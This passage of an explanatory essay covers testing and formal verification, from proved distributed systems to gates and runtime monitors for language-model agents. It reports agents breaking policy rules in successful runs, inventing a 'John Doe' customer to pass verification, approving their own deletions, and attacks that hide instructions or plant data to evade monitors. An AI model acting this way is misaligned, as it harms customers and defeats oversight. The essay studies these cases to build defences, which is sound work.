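| Code or libraries connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | The server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool accepts any program if the prover crashes |
| The proved protocol | 0 | – |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One of these was in a function generated from proved code. The function ran out of stack memory when a machine that had been offline was more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use. Bentley's proof of binary search similarly did not cover large integers.

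The proofs do seem to have worked for the part they covered. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found protocol bugs in all four, though these made up only 12 of the 555 reports. Far more reports concerned storage on a single machine (230) or management tools (160), which none of the three proofs covered. The researchers warn against comparing the totals for proved and unproved systems, since the unproved ones have many more features and users.

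A specification bug in IronFleet shows how a proof can succeed too easily. A network can deliver the same request twice, so a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. IronFleet's code discards duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers did not consider the omission a bug, because they understood the requirement differently. They added a comment to the code explaining what the specification leaves out.

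Fonseca and colleagues then automated the experiment. Their tool makes changes that disable parts of the code and checks whether verification fails, as it should. This is mutation testing applied to the specification. If a broken program still passes verification, the specification probably omits something. The search can be slow because several changes may have to match. For one function, the tool needed 8,015 attempts on average to find a combination that disabled the protection and still passed. Verification tools are easier to test, since one can give them a false claim and see whether they reject it. The researchers' toolkit combines these checks with tests of the connecting code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

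Three research prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. The study also does not measure harm. Software bugs caused only about 3 percent of the deaths counted in MacKenzie's *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), which discusses accidents with robots under human–computer interaction, not software error. But deaths are a poor measure of failure for databases and access control, because a count of deaths leaves out lost data and wrongly granted access, which matter more.

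### Running the code beside a simpler version

Amazon's ShardStore is storage software for the S3 cloud service, and by 2021 it held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data. Its code was about 44,000 lines long and changed often, so full verification seemed impractical. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative based on reference models, which are much simpler programs with the same interface as parts of ShardStore. The models total 450 lines. ShardStore's index, for example, is a complicated structure spread across a disk, but its model is an ordinary table in memory.

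A tool generates random sequences of operations and runs each operation on both the code and the model. After every step, it compares their outputs and contents. Suppose a sequence stores "x" under key 5, reboots, then reads key 5. Rebooting does nothing in the model, so the model returns "x", and ShardStore must also return "x".

Purely random sequences would waste most of the effort, because a tool that picked keys from a large range would nearly always try to read a key it had never stored. The developers therefore made the tool favour keys it had already used, and sizes close to a disk page, where bugs are common. They left most other choices random, because every deliberate choice risks building their assumptions into the tests.

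The simple comparison does not work if the machine crashes, since a crash may legitimately lose data that has not yet reached the disk. It also fails if several operations overlap. Bornholt and colleagues therefore divided the problem:

- **One operation at a time, no crashes.** The code and the model must agree.
- **One operation at a time, with crashes.** Every write returns an object that reports whether the data is safely on disk. If it reported this before the crash, the data must still be there afterwards, unless a later write replaced it. After a normal shutdown, every write must be reported as safe, which stops the code from passing by never making that promise.
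- **Several operations at once, no crashes.** One tool explores every order of steps for small, critical pieces of code. Another samples possible orders for larger tests.

They had no effective automatic check for crashes during overlapping operations.

These checks kept 16 problems out of production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving overlapping operations. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models.

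One of the crash bugs occurred only after an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore put a random identifier at both ends of each piece of data to detect damage. A crash could cut off the last bytes of one piece, and the next piece would then be written in their place, starting with a fixed two-byte marker. If the lost bytes matched the marker, the damaged piece passed the check. A clean-up routine then skipped the good piece that followed and lost it. Even after a crash at exactly the wrong place, the chance of two random bytes matching the marker is 1 in 65,536. Amazon runs tens of millions of random sequences before each release, so its tests can find some combinations of events that a few thousand tests would miss.

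The checks missed a bug in code that runs only when data is absent from a cache. More tests would not have found it, because every test used a cache so large that data was hardly ever absent. A person noticed the bug during code review. Once the developers made the cache smaller, the tests found it automatically. A developer could shrink a robot's memory or battery in the same way.

Two specialists in formal methods worked on the checks for nine months, and a third joined them for three. Engineers without that background were then able to take over most of the work, partly because the models are in Rust, the same programming language as ShardStore, and because a model that falls behind the code breaks the build.

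Amazon's developers had done only limited experiments with proving properties of these models. Another Amazon team combined the same kind of comparison with proofs for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, which can also restrict what agents do. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 1,673 lines in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. A further 5,714 lines prove, for example, that a matching "forbid" rule always leads to refusal, and that a rule accepted by Cedar's validator never causes a type error when it runs.

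Customers use a separate Rust program of 15,693 lines. Every day, a differential testing tool generates random rules, data and requests, runs both programs on them and compares the results. It spends six hours on each kind of test, usually enough for millions of inputs. Comparing results case by case is stricter than Winikoff's comparison of types of error. The model also covers the same features as the Rust code, so a proof about the model is easier to apply to the code.

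| How the team found the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Writing the model and proving its properties | 4 |
| Comparing the model with the code | 10 |
| Testing properties of the code directly | 11 |

A disagreement between the model and the code does not show which is wrong. In one case, the two measured the length of text differently. A flag emoji, for instance, can count as eight bytes, two code points or one visible character. The designers decided the feature would confuse users and removed it. In another case, the model rejected a valid internet address that the code correctly accepted.

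Proof and testing found different bugs. The definition of the validator could run forever on certain inputs, which were so rare that random testing had missed them. Lean accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that it terminates, and the developers found the bug when they attempted that proof. The proofs could not reveal bugs in the parser, which reads the text of a rule, because the team had not modelled the parser. The team found six parser bugs with tests that converted rules to text and back and checked that nothing had changed.

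Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three required inputs that the generator had failed to produce, and one of these was a mistake in the basic operation that checks whether one item belongs to another. Three involved malformed input, which the generator did not produce systematically, and three were in functions that the tests never called. Even where the tests ran every line of the code they targeted, many inputs were too simple. About 36 percent of the conditions from one generator were only "true" or "false". The 3/n limit therefore applies only to the kinds of input the generator makes. The team was still adjusting the generators in 2026, and *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) cites one change that reduced the size of the generated hierarchies.

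### Checking a log against a specification

Cedar and its model should give the same answer to the same request, but a distributed system may behave differently from run to run and still be correct. Trace validation, a form of conformance checking, therefore records a run of the code and checks whether the specification allows it.

Suppose a leader and two followers, A and B, keep copies of a list. An entry is committed once two of the three machines have it, and the system must never lose a committed entry. The leader has two entries and keeps a count of how many A is known to have. The specification has these rules:

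- Sending entries changes neither A's count nor the number of committed entries.
- A follower refuses an entry if it does not have the one before it.
- When the leader receives a confirmation from A, it sets A's count to the number confirmed and commits those entries.
- When the leader receives a refusal, both numbers stay the same.
- Messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all.

This is the leader's log:

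| Line | Event | A's count | Committed | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends only entry 2 to A | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Sends entries 1 and 2 to A | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Receives A's confirmation of two entries | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Receives a refusal from A | 0 | 2 | No |

The log contains nothing from A, so the checker has to find steps by A that could explain it. For line 3, A must have received the second message and confirmed both entries. For line 4, A could have refused the first message earlier because entry 1 was missing, and the network could have delayed the refusal. A refusal can therefore arrive at this point, but no rule allows the refusal to lower A's count from 2 to 0. The checker can match only the first three lines, so the developer knows to look at the fourth.

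Let T be the set of runs that fit the log and S the set of runs that the specification allows. The log passes if

T ∩ S ≠ ∅

A log passes if it fits at least one allowed run, so a less detailed log passes more easily. If A had stored the wrong text for entry 2, this log would be the same.

Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, found a mismatch like the one in line 4. The framework (CCF) is Microsoft software for running cloud applications on several machines, and it supports a service that keeps tamper-proof records. The machines agree on the order of transactions through a modified version of the Raft protocol. The specification is in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables, its possible starting states and the steps it may take.

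In CCF, the code let the leader's count fall after a refusal, but the specification did not. The team first changed one line of the specification to match the code. They then used the model checker to simulate random runs of the revised specification, and found a 34-state run that broke one of the main safety properties. They turned that run into a test of the real code and confirmed that a leader could commit entries when it should not. From the log, the team had learned only that the code and the specification differed. They needed the specification to find out whether the difference was dangerous, because it let them explore many more runs.

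The six most serious bugs came to light in several ways:

| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Votes could be counted wrongly while the group's membership was changing | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A new leader could commit an earlier leader's entries too soon | Comparing the code with the specification by eye |
| A leader could commit entries after a refusal | Trace validation, then simulation |
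| A follower could delete committed entries | Trace validation |
| A follower could confirm entries that might not match the leader's | Trace validation, while investigating the deletion bug |
| A machine could retire too early and leave the system stuck | Simulation, after the specification became more realistic |

Existing tests had triggered the deletion bug but passed because their checks were too weak. Trace validation compares the whole run with the specification, not just a few chosen moments. This could be useful for BDI agents, which can reach their goals by unacceptable means.

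The bug with an earlier leader's entries shows that testing can miss problems even when people know where to look. The developers wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then added a fix that passed every test. Months later, simulation of a more accurate specification showed that the fix could make the system unsafe.

Adding the log statements and improving the test driver took about a day. Getting most logs to pass took about two engineer-months, much of it spent on improving the model checker and tracing mismatches to their causes. A second, simpler specification took about a week. The team also sped up the checker by making it stop at the first allowed run that matched the log, instead of finding every such run. For one log, this cut the time from about an hour to less than a second.

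Trace validation still covers only the runs that the tests produce. Model checking of the CCF specification explored about 100 million states, while the end-to-end tests covered roughly 10,000. For the remaining states, the team has to assume that the code continues to match the specification, which is the same inductive step as in Winikoff's scheme.

MongoDB, a database company, had tried trace validation several years earlier and stopped after ten weeks. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) explain why in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*. They had hoped to check logs from hundreds of tests but checked only those from five handwritten tests and one randomized test. Only one of the handwritten tests produced logs that passed.

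Part of the trouble was that engineers had written the specification to explain and check the design, and had simplified it for that purpose. It allowed only one leader at a time, although the real database can briefly have two. The team changed or added 252 of its 345 lines to bring it closer to the code. This increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the model-checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. In one randomized run, the log violated the specification within four steps because of a flaw the company already knew about, and the remaining 2,683 steps went unchecked.

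Logging was even harder. The team wanted each log entry to record all the relevant variables at the same moment, but other parts of the program could be changing them. Locking the variables in the wrong order could freeze the database. Solving this problem took about a month.

Howard and colleagues think the MongoDB team should have let the model checker work out the missing values. Davis and colleagues had considered filling in missing values afterwards, but worried that mistakes in doing so would hide bugs. The worry is reasonable, since each missing value makes it easier for a log to pass the check. Still, CCF's incomplete logs exposed serious bugs, while MongoDB's attempt to produce fuller logs took most of the project's time. CCF also had a test driver that controlled the order of events and ran all the machines on one clock.

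In the retrospective *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (2025), Davis still considers trace-checking worthwhile. Next time, the team would make the specification match the code from the start and log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. An agent's percepts and actions are similarly easy to record, because they pass through a few well-defined points in its cycle. Its intentions may be harder to record if it interleaves several.

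### Generating tests from the specification

Conformance checking can also start from the specification, by generating runs that it allows and testing whether the code can follow them. Trace validation looks for runs of the code that the specification forbids, while test generation looks for allowed runs that the code cannot follow. The two are not interchangeable, because a program could follow every allowed run and still do something forbidden on another occasion. But if the code has only one possible result for each input, a test that confirms the right result also rules out every wrong one for that input.

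MongoDB's second attempt at conformance checking, made at the same time as the first, had this advantage. It involved Realm Sync, a since-discontinued product that let people edit data on mobile devices while offline and merged their changes later. Suppose two devices start with the list 1, 2, 3. One changes the third item to 4, and the other removes the second item. After merging, both must have the list 1, 4. MongoDB had rewritten the server in a different programming language from the devices' software, so it needed to know that both would merge changes the same way.

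Hirschhorn translated about 1,000 lines of C++ merging code into TLA+ in two weeks. The model checker then explored every case in which three devices each make one change to a list of three items, and a program turned the results into 4,913 tests. The number makes sense if each device has 17 possible changes:

- replace any of the 3 items
- insert an item in any of 4 places
- move an item to a different place, in 6 ways
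- remove any of the 3 items
- clear the list, in 1 way

and 17³ = 4,913. All the tests passed, and they covered all 86 branches of the relevant code. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 18 branches, and about eight million runs of a random testing tool had covered 79.

The original rules also allowed a device to swap two items. While Hirschhorn was checking the translation, the model checker crashed on a combination of a swap and a move, because the merging rule never finished. The C++ code had the same bug, and extensive random testing had missed it. The company left swapping out of the new server, and Hirschhorn left it out of the tests.

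The specification could reproduce this bug because it was a close translation of the code, but that also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence that the rules are right. A rule that frustrated users would have carried over into the specification and every generated test. In an extreme example from Davis and colleagues, all the devices would agree if every merge emptied the list. The tests were much better suited to their main purpose, checking that two programs followed the same rules.

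MongoDB later applied test generation to WiredTiger, the part of its database that stores data on each machine. Slides by Demirbas describe a tool that takes the graph of states from the model checker, chooses paths that cover it, and turns each path into a test. In one important case, a transaction tries to read a value while another is about to commit a change to it, and the first must wait to see the change.

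The method could suit BDI agents if the tester can control which plan the agent chooses and which actions fail, as Winikoff and Cranefield did with JACK. But with trillions of possible runs, the tester could use only a small selection.

### When AI systems write the specifications and proofs

People did most of this work by hand, including thousands of lines of proof for Cedar and months of adjustment for CCF. AI systems could greatly reduce the effort. Howard and colleagues chose model checking over proof partly to save developers' time, and suggest that advances in AI-assisted verification may make that compromise unnecessary. In a post about its later work, MongoDB hopes that once developers have built a way to test conformance, language models will be able to write the formal models.

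*SysMoBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems can write formal models of real software. Earlier benchmarks asked for smaller specifications, such as the conditions that must hold before and after a function runs, or a TLA+ model of a logic puzzle. A puzzle tests whether an AI system can use the language, but to model real software it must also understand a large body of code and decide which details to leave out, which MongoDB's engineers found difficult. *SysMoBench* scores a model partly on whether it conforms to the system's code, because a model that parses, runs and satisfies its stated properties could still describe a different system.

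Whether proofs that are easy to produce reduce the need for such checks depends on what is being proved. Proving more properties of an abstract model does not show that the code matches the model. If AI makes models and proofs easier to produce, developers may have more of them to compare with running programs.

Proofs about the code itself would remove the need for a separate model. In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for verifying Rust, including Aeneas, were not yet suitable for Cedar. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies Aeneas to cryptography, which is well suited to this approach because cryptographic routines usually have exact mathematical definitions and interact little with the outside world. If the approach becomes practical for programs like Cedar, a proof could replace much of the daily comparison between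 model and code.

Easier proofs would not replace all testing, because the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in systems whose code already had proofs. Such proofs might extend to the layer where 11 of those bugs occurred, but they would then rely on assumptions about the operating system and the hardware, and they would not by themselves correct a specification that allows duplicate requests. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that code is only as solid as its implementors' assumptions, whether people or language models write it. Antithesis sells testing, and its argument applies better to code written separately from a verified design than to code that a proof covers directly, though even a direct proof assumes that the specification is right.

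An AI system that writes both the code and the specification may make the same mistake in each, much as the coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment shared mistakes. An AI system that derives a specification from existing code may copy the code's bugs, as Hirschhorn's translation did. People can reduce these risks by writing some of the required properties and examples without looking at the code.

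Proofs that take little work to produce could also help test specifications. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicates, they wanted the verifier to reject the program, but it did not. In many systems, somebody would also have to repair the proof after each such change, which makes thousands of attempts impractical. An AI system could try to prove every altered version. A failure would mean little, since the AI might have missed a valid proof, but a successful proof of a deliberately broken program would reveal a gap in the specification.

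## Agents built on language models

A tool can check an AI-written proof before anyone relies on it, but the model in a language-model agent makes its choices while the agent is running. A BDI agent's plan library shows what the agent might try, whereas nobody can tell from a language model's billions of parameters what it will do with a particular message.

The same message can also lead to different actions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can have the program always pick the most probable piece, but a customer who words the same request differently may still get a different result.

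Rules are usually written in ordinary language too. A shop might tell its agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything with an order. Before a program can check that the agent follows this rule, somebody has to decide which tool calls count as confirming identity and which count as doing something with an order.

The program around the model is still ordinary code. It determines which tools the model can use and what happens to each call. Winikoff's grid therefore needs a separate row for the whole agent:

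| | Chosen cases | Every case within a bound | Every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules or workflow** | Replay of recorded runs | Search of call sequences up to a fixed length | Model checking, proof |
| **Code around the model** | Tests | Running every call sequence up to a fixed length | Proof of the code |
| **Whole agent** | Repeated trial runs | – | – |

Developers fill the middle and right-hand columns by replacing the model with a stub, a stand-in that can request any tool at any time. If a safety property holds with the stub, it holds with any language model, because the stub can request every sequence of calls that a model can.

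### Repeated trial runs

Only trial runs involve the model itself, and a single run of each task is weak evidence. If an agent completes a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

P(all k runs succeed) = pᵏ

P(at least one run succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.75 and k = 4, the chance that all four attempts succeed is 32 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.6 percent. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can discard failed attempts, while a shop needs the lower one because four customers may each make the same request once.

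Testers must estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, they can calculate C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For six successes in eight runs and k = 4, this is 15/70, or 21 percent. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 32 percent, and that method overestimates reliability on average.

Testers also need to calculate the chance of repeated success for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the first of two tasks and always fails at the second, while another succeeds half the time at each. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent. The average chance of succeeding four times in a row on the same task is 50 percent for the first agent and about 6 percent for the other.

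Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small open models in three versions of an agent. They ran each combination three times on 165 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, for a total of 2,970 runs. The agent always picked the most probable text, so the variation came mainly from the language model that played the customer. The repeated runs therefore measure how well the agent handles different wording more than how much its own choices vary. They cover only 165 different requests, so for a claim about new requests, the n in the 3/n bound should be the number of tasks.

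τ-bench measures success by comparing the final contents of a database with the correct contents, so an agent can succeed by breaking the rules. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, completed 22.7 percent of the airline tasks when nothing checked its actions, but it broke a safety rule in every successful run.

The SafeActBench benchmark, which *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces, uses a stricter test. An action a with serious consequences counts as supported only if

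∀r ∈ R(a), r is established before a

where R(a) is the set of things the agent must find out first. A program scores each run from the tool calls and their effects, without asking another language model for an opinion. The best combination of model and harness succeeded in 67.2 percent of cases. The same model in a different harness scored 63.4 percent, so changing only the surrounding program may make a difference of several points.

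### A gate for refunds

Suppose a shop's agent has three tools: verify a customer, make a refund and send a reply. The rule is that no refund may come before verification. A small piece of code, the gate, sits between the model and the tools and has two states:

| State | Verify | Refund | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Allow, become verified | Block | Allow |
| Verified | Allow | Allow | Allow |

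For now, we assume that there is one customer and that verification always succeeds. With the stub in place of the model, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sequences of one to five calls.

The gate allows a sequence of n calls if it consists only of replies, or if only replies come before the first verification. When the first verification is call number i, the remaining n − i calls can be anything, which gives 3ⁿ⁻ⁱ sequences. The number of allowed sequences is therefore

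1 + (3ⁿ⁻¹ + 3ⁿ⁻² + … + 1) = (3ⁿ + 1) / 2

For lengths one to five, this is 2, 5, 14, 41 and 122, or 184 in total. The gate must reject the other 179 because each contains a refund that comes too early.

Induction extends the result to conversations of any length. The claim is that the gate is in the verified state only if a verification has already taken place. This is true at the start because the gate is unverified. Only a verification changes the state, so if the claim is true before a call, it is still true afterwards. The gate allows refunds only in the verified state, so a refund can never come before a verification. The argument depends on every refund going through the gate, but not on any facts about the model.

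This proof covers only the table, and the gate's code may differ from it. The same sequences can test the code. A script sends each one to the real gate, with harmless substitutes for the tools, and compares every response with the table. The script should continue after a blocked call, as a real agent might. The 243 longest sequences are enough, since every shorter sequence is the beginning of one of them.

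These tests form a complete test suite if the code has at most four states. In that case, because the table has two states, 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 calls are enough to reveal any difference between the code and the table.

Extra states are a realistic worry. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the program let an action through on the agent's third unacceptable attempt in the same turn so that the conversation could continue. The 363 tests would expose a refund gate that did the same, but a gate that first did so on the sixth attempt would pass them all. A developer who finds such a counter in the code can lower its limit for the tests, as Amazon's developers did when they shrank a cache.

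Relaxing the assumptions exposes other mistakes. With two customers, A and B, there are five possible calls and 3,905 sequences of up to five calls. The two-state gate allows 1,955 of these sequences, but in 796 of those the agent refunds a customer it has not verified. In the simplest case, the agent verifies A and then refunds B. A correct gate has to record which customers the agent has verified. It must also wait for the result of each verification, because a model may request a verification and a refund together.

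### What a correct gate still allows

The corrected gate would allow a refund of $500 on a $50 order. The developer could prevent this by adding a rule that compares the refund amount with the order total.

A false verification is harder to prevent. In one of Sah and colleagues' retail runs, the simulated customer did not want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A gate that requires only a successful lookup would have let the agent continue.

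*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a collection of recorded attacks. The agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. A rule that requires approval before deletion raises no alarm, because the agent's own call counts as the approval.

The shop may also lose money through other tools. If the agent can issue store credit or change the price of an order, those tools need a gate too. Even the reply tool could cause a loss if the agent uses it to promise a refund that the shop must honour.

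The formal rule can also be wrong. Suppose a language model translates the policy as G(refund → F verify), which requires a verification after each refund instead of before it. This rule accepts 184 of the 363 sequences, as many as the correct rule, because reversing the order of the calls turns one rule into the other. A developer who compared only the totals would miss the mistake. Comparing the rules on each sequence reveals it, since the wrong rule accepts the two-call sequence of a refund followed by a verification and the correct rule rejects it.

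Translation errors of this kind are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. Its translations were well formed 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that being well formed is weak evidence that a formula has the right meaning.

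### Checking workflows and plans in advance

A model checker can use the same stub without a limit on length. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentVerify, a tool that models the agent as a finite-state system and treats the language model as an oracle that may give any answer. The tool then checks rules about, for example, the agent's memory, its tools and the points where a person must approve something.

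The survey also reports results for Agentproof, a workflow checker. Of 18 workflows, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent failed a rule about human approval. Checking took less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 steps. This suggests that simple mistakes are common and quick to find, although 18 workflows is a small sample.

Such checks need a workflow that exists before the agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) checks agents that write their own plan before acting. It translates the plan into a finite-state system labeled with the tool calls and the sources of the data. A model checker then looks for violations before the agent calls any tools. If one branch of a plan issues a refund without verifying the customer, the model checker returns that branch as a counterexample, and the agent can repair the plan.

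This avoids having to undo a bad action, but it suits some tasks better than others. A customer-service agent often cannot plan the whole conversation, because its next step depends on what the customer says. The developer can still check the gate in advance and then use it to handle each call as it arrives.

### Enforcing rules while the agent runs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such gates. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent tries to transfer money, a rule might check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, request the user's confirmation.

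In one experiment, a simulated household robot received instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 78.57 percent of those involving breakage or dropping. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent.

Wang and colleagues had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that the language can express the rules, but not that people would think of the right rules for a new kitchen. The test of rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples was fairer, because it used unseen cases. Those rules caught about 71 percent of the household hazards and prevented 5 of 8 driving violations.

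*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules that depend on earlier calls and on the shop's data. Before a refund, Agent-C can require that the agent has successfully looked up the customer and that the order belongs to that customer. This would stop the agent from verifying customer A and then refunding customer B's order.

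Agent-C keeps a log of calls and results. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the log plus that call could still be part of a run that satisfies the rules. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. If a limited number of attempts all fail, it issues an error that has no effect on the tools. Kamath and colleagues prove by induction that every run that completes normally satisfies the rules. They assume that nothing else changes the data at the same time, so the proof would not cover a case where another program edits an order between the check and the refund.

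On τ-bench, they also measured utility, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy:

| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The theorem predicts the perfect compliance. The rise in utility is more informative, because a gate could also achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything.

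People still need to read the formulas, as one of the rules shows. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula checks whether the payment method is the original one or whether its name contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the formula does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this, Agent-C would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card.

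*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves properties of the gate's code. A language model writes a Python function for the policy and the conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The system generates tests, then uses a verifier to try to prove that the function meets the conditions. Failures go back to the model for correction. While the agent runs, the finished function checks whether each action is allowed.

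The function still needs inputs, which a second call to a language model extracts from the agent's text. One example in the instructions for this step is a request to email alex@example.com and a person called Dona Jhonson. The expected output includes dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the request. The policy function would then apply its rules correctly to a guessed address.

VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks to zero on a benchmark with four different models. Asking a language model whether each action complied did the same, but agents finished more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard, for example 63.3 percent instead of 40.2 percent when using Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before the proof stage, so the benchmark could not measure what the proof added. The proof might matter more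 against an attacker who looks for unusual inputs that the tests missed.

### What the logs leave out

A rule about earlier events works only if the log records them. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through a monitor, without running any agents. Each of their five general rules requires approval before a certain kind of risky action. For destructive actions, the rule is

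□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the attacks in a benchmark called STAC. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, they flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. For the banking tasks, these figures were 97.4 and 79.2 percent.

The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rules treated every risky kind of action as a violation. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, a list of keywords would have given the same results. The experiment therefore mainly tests the logs. An organization that records approvals could expect far fewer false alarms from the same rules.

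Three separately built monitors, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 of the 483 STAC attacks, so a bug in one monitor is unlikely to explain the result. However, a program first has to translate each tool call into an event such as "approval", and monitors that receive the same wrongly translated log can all produce the same wrong result. An early version of this program treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, but they also appeared in the names of unrelated Slack tools.

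More detailed logs can also give attackers a way to evade checks. For example, a rule might allow a payment only if the account number appeared earlier in the agent's records, so an attacker can try to plant the number in something the agent will read. In Kekatos and colleagues' test, one planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94 to 99 percent of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each piece of data to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection.

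### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

A gate that blocks a bad action does not make the agent choose a good one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats this as the most important finding in research on enforcement, and relies on Sah and colleagues for it. They added a verifier to the agent, but it was a prompt to the same language model instead of a fixed program. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed, and the share they completed without breaking a rule:

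| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was very low with the verifier, but it was no higher without it, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. The verifier's main drawback was the extra computation, since it at least doubled the text the models had to process.

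Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in the retail tasks. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where nearly all of that model's completed retail tasks still broke a rule. They attribute over 93 percent of its retail violations to invented identifiers, which a verifier that only reads text may not detect. They propose, but did not test, a fixed program that would reject any identifier that did not come from the customer or an earlier lookup.

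Fixed gates have done better elsewhere. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates for a newer version of the airline tasks, where the tools would carry out changes that the airline's policy forbids. The gates read the current data before each change and block any change that breaks the policy. They raised the success rate of the small model GPT-4o mini from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a further 15 sets of runs confirmed the improvement. Blocking helped because the agent received an explicit refusal instead of making a mistake unnoticed, and could then try something else.

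A guard can also make almost no difference. *OSGuard* (2026) reports a test on agents that operate a desktop computer. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8 to 33.3 percent, while safe completions stayed at 62.2 percent. The percentages are consistent with 45 tasks. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded. Three changed outcomes are too few to tell whether the guard is useful.

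### Predicting violations from past runs

Some hazards build up over several steps that are harmless on their own. For example, a household robot may turn on the stove and later leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel, which becomes dangerous if it stays away too long. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, formerly called Pro2Guard, that tries to predict such hazards from earlier runs.

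ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation followed another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those times the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability of this change is 31/184, or about 17 percent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

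The refund agent shows how such a model makes predictions. Suppose that an unverified customer is waiting, and at each step the model verifies the customer with probability 0.6, replies with probability 0.3 and attempts a refund with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability that it attempts a refund before verifying. A reply leaves the situation unchanged, so

x = 0.1 + 0.3x

and x = 1/7, or about 14 percent. The chance of staying safe is about 86 percent. If the developer has set the limit at 90 percent, ProbGuard intervenes.

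ProbGuard's designers tested two responses on household tasks. One stops the robot, and the other warns the language model and lets it reconsider.

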